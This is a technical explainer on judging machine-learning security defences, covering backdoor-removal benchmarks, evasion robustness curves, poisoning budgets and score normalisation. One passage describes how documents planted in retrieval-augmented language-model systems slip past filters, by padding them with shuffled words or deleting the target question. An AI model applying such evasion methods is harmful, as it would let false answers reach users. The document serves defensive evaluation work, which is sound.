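To separate these effects, the auditors trained a twin of each attacked model with the same settings and random seed but without the poison, then ran the same defence on both. The twin's loss in accuracy is called the tare, after the term for the weight of an empty container.

BackdoorBench does not accept a poisoning rate of zero, so most twins had ten poisoned images among 50,000. The auditors used a twin as a control only if its attack success rate was below 5%. They also ran some twins with no poisoned images, which changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

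In the main comparison they trained models on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack, using 11 random seeds. Before any defence, the attacked models averaged 91.64% clean accuracy and the twins 93.71%. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model a little further on clean images, lowered clean accuracy by 1.01 points in the attacked models and only 0.13 in the twins. But SAU, a method that makes the model unlearn adversarial examples, lowered it by 1.39 points in the attacked models and 2.70 in the twins.

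Seven of the eight defences lowered the unattacked twins' scores by between 0.13 and 5.70 points on average. The eighth, anti-backdoor learning, lowered them by 33 points, which the auditors recorded as a failure of the defence. A benchmark that tests defences only on attacked models cannot detect such a failure.

The difference matters to anyone who downloads a model without knowing whether it contains a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is p, the expected loss of accuracy is

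**(1 − p) × tare + p × loss on the attacked model**

With p = 0.1, SAU's expected loss is 0.9 × 2.70 + 0.1 × 1.39 = 2.57 points, nearly twice the figure a benchmark would report.

Comparison with the twin does not isolate the accuracy lost to removal either. Averaged over the seven defences, the attacked models lost 2.34 points and the twins lost 1.98. The difference is 0.36 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.98. Comparing final accuracies instead gives a difference of 2.42 points, because the attacked models were about two points behind before the defence. The auditors report both figures and do not claim that either measures the accuracy lost to removal.

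They also found that the accuracy loss depends on how much clean data the defender has. On models without a backdoor, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. Accuracy losses are therefore not comparable between papers that give the defender different amounts of clean data.

#### The training schedule in three attacks

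The second problem came from a settings file. Training usually starts with large adjustments to the model and moves to smaller ones later, which is called annealing. BackdoorBench trains its attacked models for 100 passes through the data. For three of the 16 attacks the auditors count in the benchmark (WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware), the file schedules the first reduction in step size at pass 100, so the run ends before the reduction can take effect.

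These attacks originally used the same milestones in runs of 600 to 1,000 passes. The benchmark shortened the runs but kept the milestones, which its 2022 paper lists for two of the attacks. The resulting models are under-trained. On the public leaderboard for the CIFAR datasets, the three attacks had the lowest starting accuracies in 30 of 31 comparisons at poisoning rates up to 5%.

Fine-tuning can improve an under-trained model, so a defence that seems to raise accuracy by removing a backdoor may only have continued the training. To test this explanation, the auditors swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets, keeping everything else the same. They then measured the tare for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD), which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher. A negative tare in the table is a gain in accuracy.

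| Attack | Schedule | Twin's accuracy before defence | Average tare, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never annealed (original setting) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Annealed | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets | Annealed (original setting) | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets | Never annealed | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The sign followed the schedule in 131 of 132 combinations of random seed and defence, which is strong evidence that the schedule, rather than the type of attack, turned the loss into a gain. Annealing also improved removal. The three defences removed BadNets in all 33 runs with annealing, but in only 15 of 33 without it.

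An operator who receives an under-trained model will benefit from fine-tuning it. But it is a mistake to attribute that improvement to removing the backdoor, or to compare it with the performance a fully trained model loses when it is defended.

#### How DER hides the sign

On the original WaNet models, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 3.14 points. The fall in accuracy is therefore −3.14, and max(0, −3.14) is 0, so the DER is the same as if accuracy had not changed. A reader who sees only the DER cannot tell that the attacked models were unusually weak at the start.

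The auditors checked how often clipping replaced a negative number with zero on the public leaderboard, using five defences at 10% poisoning. It did so in 13 of 15 results for the never-annealed attacks, and in none of 25 results for properly trained models that the poison had not badly damaged.

Removing the clip would not solve the problem, because the false gain would then raise DER, by about 1.5 points out of 100 for the WaNet models. The auditors propose measuring the loss relative to a clean model trained on the benchmark's standard schedule. Every attack would then have the same reference, and an attack's faulty schedule could no longer create a gain.

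The auditors read 48 papers that propose backdoor defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found two whose claims of no accuracy loss depend on the under-trained models. One reported that its defence, TSBD, gave an average accuracy of 91.70%, compared with 91.34% for the undefended models. Without the two attacks whose models were never annealed, the averages are 91.21% with the defence and 91.46% without it.

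#### The re-ranking of twelve defences

The auditors then recalculated the leaderboard's DERs with the new reference. The table shows the averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10 at 10% poisoning. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and using no defence scores 50 under the original formula.

| Defence | Original DER | Rank | DER with clean-model reference | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 94.69 | 1 | 93.12 | 1 |
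| Anti-backdoor learning | 90.26 | 2 | 88.69 | 2 |
| I-BAU | 88.62 | 3 | 87.20 | 3 |
| Fine-tuning | 74.25 | 4 | 73.75 | 4 |
| Neural Cleanse | 72.20 | 5 | 70.70 | 7 |
| Fine-pruning | 71.89 | 6 | 70.93 | 6 |
| NAD | 71.85 | 7 | 71.22 | 5 |
| CLP | 53.44 | 8 | 51.88 | 8 |
| Spectral signatures | 50.70 | 9 | 49.22 | 9 |
| D-BR | 50.28 | 10 | 48.72 | 10 |
| DBD | 49.50 | 11 | 47.94 | 12 |
| Activation clustering | 49.45 | 12 | 47.97 | 11 |

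The correction changes very little. Neural Cleanse swaps places with NAD, and DBD with activation clustering, but the first pair was originally only 0.35 points apart and the second only 0.05.

The do-nothing value is more useful for reading this table than the re-ranking. Five of the twelve defences score between 49 and 54, close to the score of 50 for leaving the backdoored model unchanged. A reader who did not know this might conclude that these defences are about half as effective as a perfect one.

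A defence can also score near 50 after severely damaging the model. On the same leaderboard, D-BR averaged 50.28, about the score of a defence that does nothing. For four of the attacks, however, it left models with clean accuracies between 11% and 29%, too low for most purposes.

Anti-backdoor learning ranks second in the table, although it badly damaged the twin models that were never poisoned. Its rank reflects only its performance on attacked models, so an operator who expects most models to be clean should be wary of using it.

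The correction did not change the order of defences within any one attack. All the defences start from the same attacked model, so moving the reference point changes every accuracy loss by the same amount. In the auditors' own experiments, which compared eight defences over nine attacks, none of the 28 pairs of defences changed places in average DER. When they added five more defences, one of the 78 pairs changed places.

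Repairing the schedule, by contrast, produces different models. When the auditors did this for WaNet, three of the 28 pairs changed places in DER, but those pairs had originally differed too little to rank reliably from run to run. The team can therefore still use the leaderboard to choose among defences against one attack. It should be more careful with claims that a defence does not reduce accuracy, and with comparisons of accuracy loss between attacks. The experiments cover only small image datasets and a few networks, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere.

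### Attack success without a backdoor

In all the backdoor scores, the ideal ASR is zero, but a model with no backdoor can have an ASR above zero. It may make an ordinary mistake that happens to match the attacker's target, or the trigger may distort the photograph enough to mislead any model.

In the *TARE* audit, the twins that passed the 5% check had background ASRs between 0.6% and 4.5%. For SIG, an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image, four of five twins failed the check because the pattern also changes a clean model's predictions. The test then partly measures evasion, and removing the backdoor would not bring the ASR to zero.

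The number of classes can also affect the ASR. Pang and colleagues tested an attack called ESB with a mostly transparent trigger, which ESB cannot recognise. The ASR was 10.3% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 1.0% on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. These rates are almost exactly one in ten and one in a hundred, which suggests that the trigger had no effect and the "successes" were photographs that the model would have put in the target class anyway.

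B's remaining ASR of 8% may therefore come only partly from the backdoor, or not at all. If a clean model scores 1% on the same test, most of that 8% probably comes from the backdoor. If a clean model also scores 8%, B may have removed the backdoor completely, and its 1 − ASR of 0.92 is the best score anyone could expect. A tester can find out which is true by running the same triggered photographs through a clean model and reporting its ASR beside the others.

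A defence can create the behaviour it is supposed to remove. In the audit, NPD, a defence that adds a filtering layer to the model, made three never-poisoned twins respond to the trigger, with ASRs of 99%, 71% and 64%. DER treats any rise in ASR as no change, so in these cases it would reflect only the loss of accuracy.

### Detectors that rank well and decide badly

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC measures only the order of the scores, but a working detector has to compare each score with a threshold.

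*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. The paper is about language models that retrieve documents before answering a question. An attacker plants documents containing a false answer, and a filter is meant to block them before they reach the model. The study covers ten filters and four document collections (general, medical, financial and legal).

In the medical collection, the planted documents were much shorter than the genuine ones. A detector that looked only at length caught all of them, and so did a filter that Kumar and Sahaym had trained. When they padded the planted documents to a normal length with shuffled words, the filter's AUROC was still 0.953, but at its usual threshold it missed 98.6% of them. The share of planted documents that reached the language model rose from 0% to 94%.

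For example, suppose the planted documents originally score about 0.99, the genuine ones about 0.01, and the threshold is 0.5. After padding, the planted documents score about 0.2. They still rank above the genuine ones, so the AUROC stays high, but none reaches the threshold.

Lowering the threshold can partly fix this. When Kumar and Sahaym set it to give a 5% false-alarm rate, the filter missed 32.1% of the planted documents instead of 98.6%. That is still far more than most readers would expect from an AUROC of 0.953.

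Changing the threshold does not help if the score separates poisoned passages from clean ones poorly. The software for PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question, left the rest unchanged, and tested RAGuard, a published filter that they rebuilt. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 and its miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the miss rate was still 79.6%.

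False-alarm rates can also differ from their targets. DRS, a filter with a 1% target, flagged 10.3% of genuine documents across the four collections. The first stage of another filter, TrustRAG, would look excellent on miss rate alone, because it missed only 0.9% of the planted documents in the financial collection, but it also blocked 66.5% of the genuine ones.

These experiments are fairly small, with 40 test questions for each collection, and the largest failure was in the researchers' own filter. They do not recommend that filter, because an attacker who knew about it got 97.7% of planted documents past it. However, published evaluations often omit the same information. Of the 21 that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 included no false-alarm rate at the threshold the filter would actually use.

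Thresholds cause a similar problem for some backdoor removers. ANP, which leads the table of twelve, removes neurons up to a threshold, and the benchmark's code sets that threshold by measuring ASR on the test set. A real defender normally does not have the trigger, so cannot measure ASR. When the auditors used a rule based only on clean accuracy, ANP still removed BadNets in all 11 runs, but its average damage to the never-poisoned twins rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

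## Checking whether the defences faced equally hard tests

A defence can earn a high score because the attack against it was weak. In *SoK*, their review of how researchers test backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues ran the AdvDoor attack on undefended ResNet-18 image classifiers. It succeeded on 99.2% of triggered images from CIFAR-100, but on only 5.9% from MNIST and 0.02% from ImageNet. On ImageNet, a defence that did nothing would score 0.9998 on 1 − ASR (attack success rate).

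The undefended result exposes that kind of weakness, but not an attack that works well on an undefended model and is easily stopped by a particular defence. A filter that removes unusual-looking training images will catch a crude poisoner. But an attacker who knows how the filter measures "unusual" can make poison that scores low on that measure, as Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*. Such adaptive attacks have overturned many published defence results. Even setting these aside, *Pick Your Poison* (2026) warns that many poisoning defences have faced only attackers who chose their examples at random or by a basic rule, which can greatly understate a model's vulnerability.

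### Budgets have no exchange rate

The difficulty of two tests is hard to compare when their attack budgets are in different units. For example, a data filter might face poison in 5% of the training data, a backdoor remover might face a 3×3-pixel trigger, and an adversarially trained model might face changes of up to 8/255.

Even though the trigger and the perturbation both alter pixels, which one is larger depends on how size is measured. On a colour image of 32×32 pixels, the trigger covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels and can turn each from black to white. The evasion attacker can alter all 1,024, but can change each colour value by only about 3% of its range (8/255). The evasion attack is 114 times larger by number of pixels, but the trigger is 32 times larger by the largest change to a single value. The trigger is also larger by the square root of the summed squared changes, which is at most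 √27 = 5.2 for the trigger and √3072 × 8/255 = 1.7 for the evasion attack. The 5% does not fit on any of these scales, because it counts training examples.

A single attack can also have several budgets. Geiping and colleagues describe a backdoor attack in which the attacker makes small changes to some of the training images and later pastes a patch onto a test image. The share of images changed, the size of each change and the size of the patch are separate limits. The attacker's knowledge is another limit, which *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) varied by giving attackers between 1% and 100% of the defender's training data.

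Budgets in the same unit can still be hard to compare. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) ran label flipping, backdoor and evasion attacks through one pipeline, against models that classify network traffic as benign or malicious. Two of the models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, make predictions from 2,000 labelled rows that the user supplies with each task. On one dataset, both models stayed above 99% accuracy under a 10% budget for flipped labels. When the attacker instead planted a trigger in ten rows, or 0.5%, the models classified 96% and 99.7% of the triggered malicious traffic as benign. The trigger was deliberately extreme, and the two attacks have different aims, but the results show that a smaller budget doesn't necessarily mean a milder attack.

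A tester could match the budgets of different attacks by the damage they do to an undefended model, but the match would depend on the model. With a 20% budget for flipped labels, TabPFN-2.5 still had 98.9% accuracy, while TabICL's accuracy fell to 88.2%. Attacks that do equal damage to an undefended model may also differ in how hard they are to defend against.

Attack strengths cannot be converted to a common scale even within evasion, where researchers limit perturbations in several ways. *RobustBench* has separate leaderboards for a limit on the change to each colour value and a limit on the total change. For ten RobustBench models, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average gap of 23.5 points between accuracy under one kind of limit and the lowest accuracy across several kinds.

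### How scores change along one budget

Since nobody can convert the budgets, the next best thing is to see how each score changes as its own budget grows. For evasion, *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting the error against the size of the perturbation. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, write the curve as

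**R(ε) = P[there is an x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y]**

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f(x′) the class the model assigns to the altered input x′, and d the chosen measure of distance. R(0) is the ordinary error rate, and R(ε) never decreases as ε grows. Robust accuracy at budget ε is 1 − R(ε).

Risse and colleagues tested five small networks on CIFAR-10. The table converts their error rates into robust accuracy.

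| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (AT) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Maximum margin with adversarial training (MMR + AT) | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Maximum margin for several distances (MMR-UNIV) | 46% | 26% | 9% |
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |

Adversarial training is the best method at a perturbation budget of 1/255, but at 8/255 it is the worst of the four methods that aim for robustness. Someone who wanted to promote adversarial training or KW could therefore choose a budget that favours it.

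Curves cross because models differ in how far their inputs lie from the boundary between classes. Suppose every input to one model needs a change slightly larger than ε to cross the boundary. For a second model, half the inputs need a tiny change and half a very large one. At ε the first model scores 100% and the second 50%, but at 2ε the first scores 0% and the second still scores 50%. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two separate sets of budgets, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one wins throughout the first set and the other throughout the second. Testing a few more budgets therefore doesn't guarantee that the order will hold at untested ones. Of the 22 papers they checked from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 had results for only one budget.

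The budget also affects how far one defence leads another. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), models trained with PGD attacks scored 47.0% at 8/255, while those trained with FreeAT, which needs less compute, scored 40.2%. At 16/255 the scores were 22.3% and 0%.

The fair budget is not obvious. Developers often train a model to resist changes up to a stated size, and a test with much larger changes may penalise them for missing a target they never set. Croce and colleagues report that one criticism of the DEEPSEC benchmark is that it tested models under threat models other than those used in training. But a real attacker has no reason to stay within the developers' limit. For the road signs, the operator has to judge how large a change could pass unnoticed.

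Abad and colleagues report similar figures for backdoors. The table gives the average ASR on CIFAR-100 for four defences as the share of poisoned data increases, and the range of clean accuracy in the same tests. Metasift looks for a clean subset of the training data, PDB plants the defender's own harmless backdoor, and Trap and Replace confines the backdoor to one part of the network, then replaces that part.

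| Defence | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 8.3 | 22.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 9–13% |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 48–55% |
| NAD | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 62–65% |
| PDB | 34.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 | 61–65% |

Metasift has the lowest ASR of the four at the 0.5% rate and the highest at 20%, but its clean accuracy is below 13% at both rates, so it is not much use at either. NAD is ahead of PDB until the rate reaches 20%, where PDB is ahead, but the gaps are only two to four points.

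Attacks on NAD and PDB succeed less often at a 5% poisoning rate than at 1%, which seems odd. A likely reason is that the averages cover different attacks. One of the attacks tested, Narcissus, is a clean-label attack that alters images from a single class. Each class makes up only 1% of CIFAR-100, so Narcissus could not be run at the higher rates, and those averages probably leave out the attack that these defences handle worst. The curve can show the effect of the poisoning rate only if every point on it covers the same attacks.

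### What 183 papers on backdoor defences tested

Abad and colleagues analysed 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences. More than 73% tested their defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet. Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that the 73% used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, but they leave out "only" in their introduction, so the share of papers with no harder test is uncertain.

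The review is also inconsistent about adaptive attacks. According to its introduction, researchers almost never test a defence against attackers who know about it, but by the review's own count, 58% of the papers consider such an attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). The count is more reliable, but it still means that about four papers in ten consider no adaptive attacker.

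In their own experiments, Abad and colleagues used three datasets, four networks and five attacks. They attempted more than 3,000 runs and report 2,798 successful ones, which took over 170 days of computing. They selected 16 defences, as given in their abstract and listed by name in a table, although their list of contributions gives the number as 15. They compared 13 of these on ASR and clean accuracy and tested the other three, which are detectors, separately.

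Changing the dataset could reverse the ranking of two defences. On CIFAR-100, NAD kept clean accuracy above 60%, while Metasift left the model unusable. On ImageNet, Metasift kept clean accuracy at about 71% and ASR below 1.5%, while NAD reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%. The researchers ran every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved several of them.

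To measure consistency across datasets, they propose the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). For each experimental set-up e, they take a defence's ASR on every dataset i and find the average distance from the mean. They then average over set-ups:

**MADS = (1 / (E × D)) × Σₑ Σᵢ |ASRₑ,ᵢ − mean ASRₑ|**

E is the number of set-ups and D is the number of datasets. If a defence leaves an ASR of 10%, 20% and 60% on three datasets, the mean is 30%, the distances from the mean are 20, 10 and 30 points, and the MADS is 20. A lower score means the defence is more consistent.

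A defence that leaves ASR at 95% everywhere has a perfect MADS of 0, because MADS measures consistency, not protection. It also leaves out clean accuracy. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the scores closest to zero in the experiments, but on ImageNet clean accuracy was only about 14% with Trap and Replace and 2% with I-BAU, and PDB failed altogether. MADS is useful for finding defences that depend heavily on the dataset, but ranking defences by it would be a mistake.

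### Standard tests in each field

Evasion researchers have the most uniform tests. For *RobustBench*, Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, at budgets fixed in advance. The software flags results that may be unreliable, and if anyone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard also shows the lower score.

As of July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 20 on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for total change, and 38 on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard. None of the CIFAR-10 entries was published after 2024, so the newest defences may be missing. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10 and one by Wang and colleagues first on CIFAR-100. That study used a quarter of the test images and three of the four attacks, and its scores were about half a point above the official ones.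 In 2021, the top two CIFAR-10 entries were 0.7 points apart, so small departures from the standard test can affect the ranking.

Evasion tests outside the leaderboard are less uniform. Mahmood and colleagues tested nine published defences against the same attacks, in which the attacker could not see inside the model. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence. The researchers consider comparisons between papers invalid when the papers assume different attackers.

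Backdoor researchers have BackdoorBench, which provides shared code and a public leaderboard, but they have no equivalent of AutoAttack that everyone runs. The five most common attacks in the 183 papers all date from 2021 or earlier. Abad and colleagues recommend a public list of baseline results that every new paper would have to include.

Work on poisoning is even more fragmented. Another review, *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025), offers a common benchmark with more than 32 attack and defence strategies. It covers only federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, so it would not help much with the road-sign filter. The review found that earlier studies mostly tested attacks and defences in isolation and under inconsistent settings. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine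 Learning in Industrial IoT*, describe much the same problem in 50 studies of networked industrial equipment.

### How unequal tests bias a joint ranking

A weak test raises a defence's score, so a joint ranking tends to favour defences against whichever threat has the weakest tests. Suppose the adversarially trained model scored 0.58 against AutoAttack, while the backdoor remover scored 0.92 (1 − ASR) against a yellow square that its developers already knew about. If an attacker designed a trigger to survive the remover and succeeded half the time, the remover would score 0.50 and fall to second place, even though neither defence had changed.

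A test can also be too hard. AutoAttack assumes an attacker with full access to the model, which someone putting stickers on signs may not have. An attack's budget, the maximum size of its changes, can also be so large that the test no longer measures resistance to a skilled attacker. Nassiri and colleagues checked for this by comparing their evasion attack with random noise at the same budget. On one dataset, the attack fooled TabICL 35 percentage points more often than noise did at the smallest budget. At the largest budget, the difference was only 0.6 points, because almost any change of that size fooled the model.

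In the extreme case, a model is never exposed to the attack. Nassiri and colleagues trained XGBoost, a conventional model, on clean data as a control, and its backdoor ASR was zero at every budget. A ranking that included that zero would put XGBoost first, although the study had not tested its resistance to poisoning.

Subtracting a standard correction from every score does not remove the bias, because a stronger attack affects some defences more than others. Dividing each score by the best result achieved on that threat does not remove it either, because that result comes from the same unequal tests.

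### A thousand photographs or twenty training runs

Scores also differ in what counts as one trial. The adversarially trained model's 0.58 comes from 1,000 photographs, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points. In targeted poisoning, each trial usually needs its own target and its own training run. If a defence stops the attack in 15 of 20 runs, its score is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 0.89. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 800 runs.

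The larger sample is not always better evidence, because all thousand photographs test the same trained model and don't show what would happen if the team trained it again. Suppose the backdoor remover cuts ASR to 4% in eight training runs out of ten and leaves it at 98% in the other two. The average is 23%, but a tester who examined only one of the successful models would report 4%, give or take about one point.

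Results can vary widely between repeated runs of the same experiment. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success rate fluctuated widely for more than half of them. Nassiri and colleagues ran five trials with 1,000 test rows each, and TabICL's accuracy under a 20% label-flipping budget had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. The limited number of test rows would explain only about one point of that.

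The choice of targets also affects how hard a test is. According to *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025), averaging over random targets mixes inputs that are easy to attack with ones that are hard. Two defences with the same 75% average could have been tested on targets of quite different difficulty, so a fair comparison uses the same targets for both.

### Checks before converting any score

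Converting a score to another scale cannot fix a bad test, so the team should make these checks on every row before converting anything. If a row fails a check, the team should either repeat the test or drop the row.

1. **Did the attack work without the defence?** The paper should give the result for an undefended model with the same data and network. The defended model must also have faced the attack.
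2. **What could the attacker change and know?** The team should write down each limit in its own unit, including access to the model and training data, and compare it with what an attacker on the road could do.
3. **Does the order hold at other budgets?** If two defences for the same threat swap places, the team should keep the results separate by budget and choose the one closest to its own situation.
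4. **Did the attacker know about the defence?** A score against an unaware attacker should carry that label, and the team should not rank it against scores from adaptive tests.
5. **Did the attack do better than a harmless control?** For evasion, the control is random noise of the same size. For a backdoor, it is a clean model shown the same triggered photographs.
6. **Do the data and network resemble the real system?** A result on handwritten digits is weak evidence about photographs of road signs.
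7. **How many times did the testers train the model?** The team should record this separately from the number of test inputs. If the answer is once, it should ask for repeat runs before treating the score as a property of the defence.

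## Converting the scores to one scale

Even if the data filter (P), the backdoor remover (B) and the adversarially trained model (E) have all passed those checks, their scores have different formulas and do-nothing values, so the team has to convert them before putting them in one column. JRC's *Step 4* (2018), a set of slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls this step normalisation and defines it as adjusting variables to a common scale before combining them. It lists six methods and warns that they may produce different rankings.

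Two measures can share a unit and still not be comparable. The European Commission's *Step 4. Normalisation* (2023) gives the example of national income per person and research funding per person. Both are in euros, but a difference of 100 euros is trivial for the first and may be large for the second. Likewise, a difference of the same size can matter more in one of the team's three fractions than in another.

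### What survives a change of scale

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes one can make to the numbers without losing the facts they represent.

| Scale | Example | Permitted conversions | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any that keep different things different | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any that preserve the order | Greater or less; the median |
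| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Equal differences; the mean |
| Ratio | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant | "Twice as much" |

A conclusion should still hold after any conversion the scale permits. For example, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

An average of attack success rates (ASRs) can fail this test. Suppose testers try three triggers on two defended models. On model X the triggers work on 2%, 50% and 50% of photographs, and on model Y each works on 10%. The average share of attempts blocked is 66% for X and 90% for Y, so Y ranks higher. The testers could instead measure how many photographs an attacker has to try, on average, before one works, which is 1 divided by the success rate. For X that gives 50, 2 and 2, an average of 18, and for Y it gives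 10, which reverses the ranking.

X now leads, although the new measure never changes the order of two results on the same trigger. Y has the higher median on both measures, with 90% of attempts blocked against 50% for X, and 10 attempts against 2.

Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, finds Stevens's argument plausible but recounts a long dispute about it. Critics replied that statistical procedures make assumptions about how numbers are distributed, not about the type of scale, and that anyone can do arithmetic on any numbers. Stevens conceded that averages of ordinal data often give useful results, but warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

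Hand attributes part of the dispute to different aims. Some people measure to represent a real relationship, and others to predict something. A converted defence score with no clear meaning could still be useful if it predicted how many signs the vehicles would misread, but the team would need records of real attacks to check that. Without those records, the team has to justify the score by what it represents.

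### Which scale the defence scores have

Attack success and robust accuracy are both on a ratio scale when they count photographs, because 8% is half of 16% and zero means none. But if "protection" means how hard an attacker has to work, equal drops in attack success do not give equal gains in protection. Lowering attack success from 98% to 88% raises the average number of attempts per success from 1.02 to 1.14, while lowering it from 11% to 1% raises the average from 9 to 100. As a measure of attacker effort, the rate is only ordinal, and even the order holds only for a stated attack budget.

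Ratios of DER scores are not meaningful because DER, unlike the recovery ratio, has no true zero. B's score of 0.935 therefore doesn't make it almost twice as good as applying no defence, which scores 0.5. DER can be treated as an interval scale only if the reader accepts that a one-point change in attack success and a one-point change in clean accuracy are equally important.

Every conversion to one scale requires an assumption that links the three threats, even if the scores for each threat are on a ratio scale. Length and weight are both measured on ratio scales, but nobody can say whether three metres is more than two kilograms.

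### Min-max scores and z-scores

The min-max method assumes that the worst listed defences against each threat are equally bad and the best ones equally good:

**min-max score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)**

The tester applies this conversion to each threat separately. It is simple and keeps the relative gaps between defences against the same threat, but the result depends on which defences are in the list. The table shows four invented defences, A to D, each tested on two threats. B here is not the backdoor remover. The last two columns give the mean of each defence's converted scores.

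| Defence | Threat 1 | Threat 2 | Mean when the list is A, B, C | Mean when the list includes D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.29 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.35 | – | 0.10 |

Adding D moves B from second place to first, although D comes last and the results for A and B have not changed. D's score of 0.10 lowers the minimum for threat 1, which shrinks A's lead over B on that threat from 0.67 to 0.29. B's lead on threat 2 is still 0.60. A seller who wanted B to win could therefore add a useless product to the comparison.

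A z-score measures how far a defence is from the average of its rivals:

**z-score = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores**

The z-score uses every result instead of only the two extremes, so one odd value usually matters less. It does not help in this example, though, because adding defence D reverses the order of A and B. With three defences, the mean z-scores are 0.59 for A and 0.52 for B. Adding D leaves A at 0.59 but raises B to 1.00.

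A defence with a z-score of zero is average for the group being compared, but it may still give protection. Of the twelve backdoor defences in the *TARE* leaderboard comparison, fine-tuning ranks fourth, with a DER of 74.25 and a z-score of 0.38. Five of the twelve score about the same as doing nothing. Removing those five lowers fine-tuning's z-score to −0.67, which makes a slightly good defence look rather poor even though its DER has not changed.

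Neither method works on the team's own table, because it has only one defence for each threat. The highest and lowest scores within each threat are therefore the same, and both formulas divide zero by zero. Applying min-max to the whole column gives 1 for the backdoor remover, 0.48 for the filter and 0 for the adversarially trained model, but this only rescales the scores and keeps their original, meaningless order.

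The team could also convert scores to ranks or to categories such as "weak" and "strong". Ranks stay the same under any order-preserving conversion, but they treat a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 0.50, and a defence's rank still depends on which others are in the list. Categories are easy to read but depend heavily on where the boundary is set. If "strong" starts at 0.60, E is weak by robust accuracy (0.58) and strong by share of damage removed (0.617).

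### Share of damage removed

The share of damage removed extends the recovery ratio to all three threats. It avoids any dependence on rivals because both ends of its scale are fixed:

**share of damage removed = (result with defence − result without defence) / (result without attack − result without defence)**

For B, the result is the attack success rate, and its value without an attack is assumed to be zero.

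| Defence | Calculation | Share removed | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 18/24 | 0.75 | Accuracy recovered on ordinary photographs |
| B | 90/98 | 0.918 | Marked photographs that the model no longer puts in the attacker's class |
| E | 58/94 | 0.617 | Photographs that the model still classifies correctly after a search for a harmful change |

This is the best of the simple conversions for the team's purpose. Adding another defence to the list cannot change the scores of the others. Switching from accuracy to error, or from fractions to percentages, doesn't change the scores either, because the formula divides one difference by another. For the same reason, it works even on an interval scale, where a ratio of two scores would be meaningless.

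The formula is now the same for all three defences, but it still measures different events. A gain of 0.01 represents 0.24 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs for P and 0.98 points of attack success on marked photographs for B. B removed a larger share of the damage in its own test than P did in its own, but it does not necessarily prevent more damage on the road.

The tester also has to choose which no-attack result to use for comparison, and this choice changes the score. If a clean model would put 4% of the marked photographs in the attacker's class anyway, B's share is 90/94, or 0.957. If the tester compares E with its own clean accuracy of 86% instead of the undefended model's 94%, E's share rises from 0.617 to 0.674. Using E's own clean accuracy is hard to justify, because it gives E a higher score for reducing clean accuracy.

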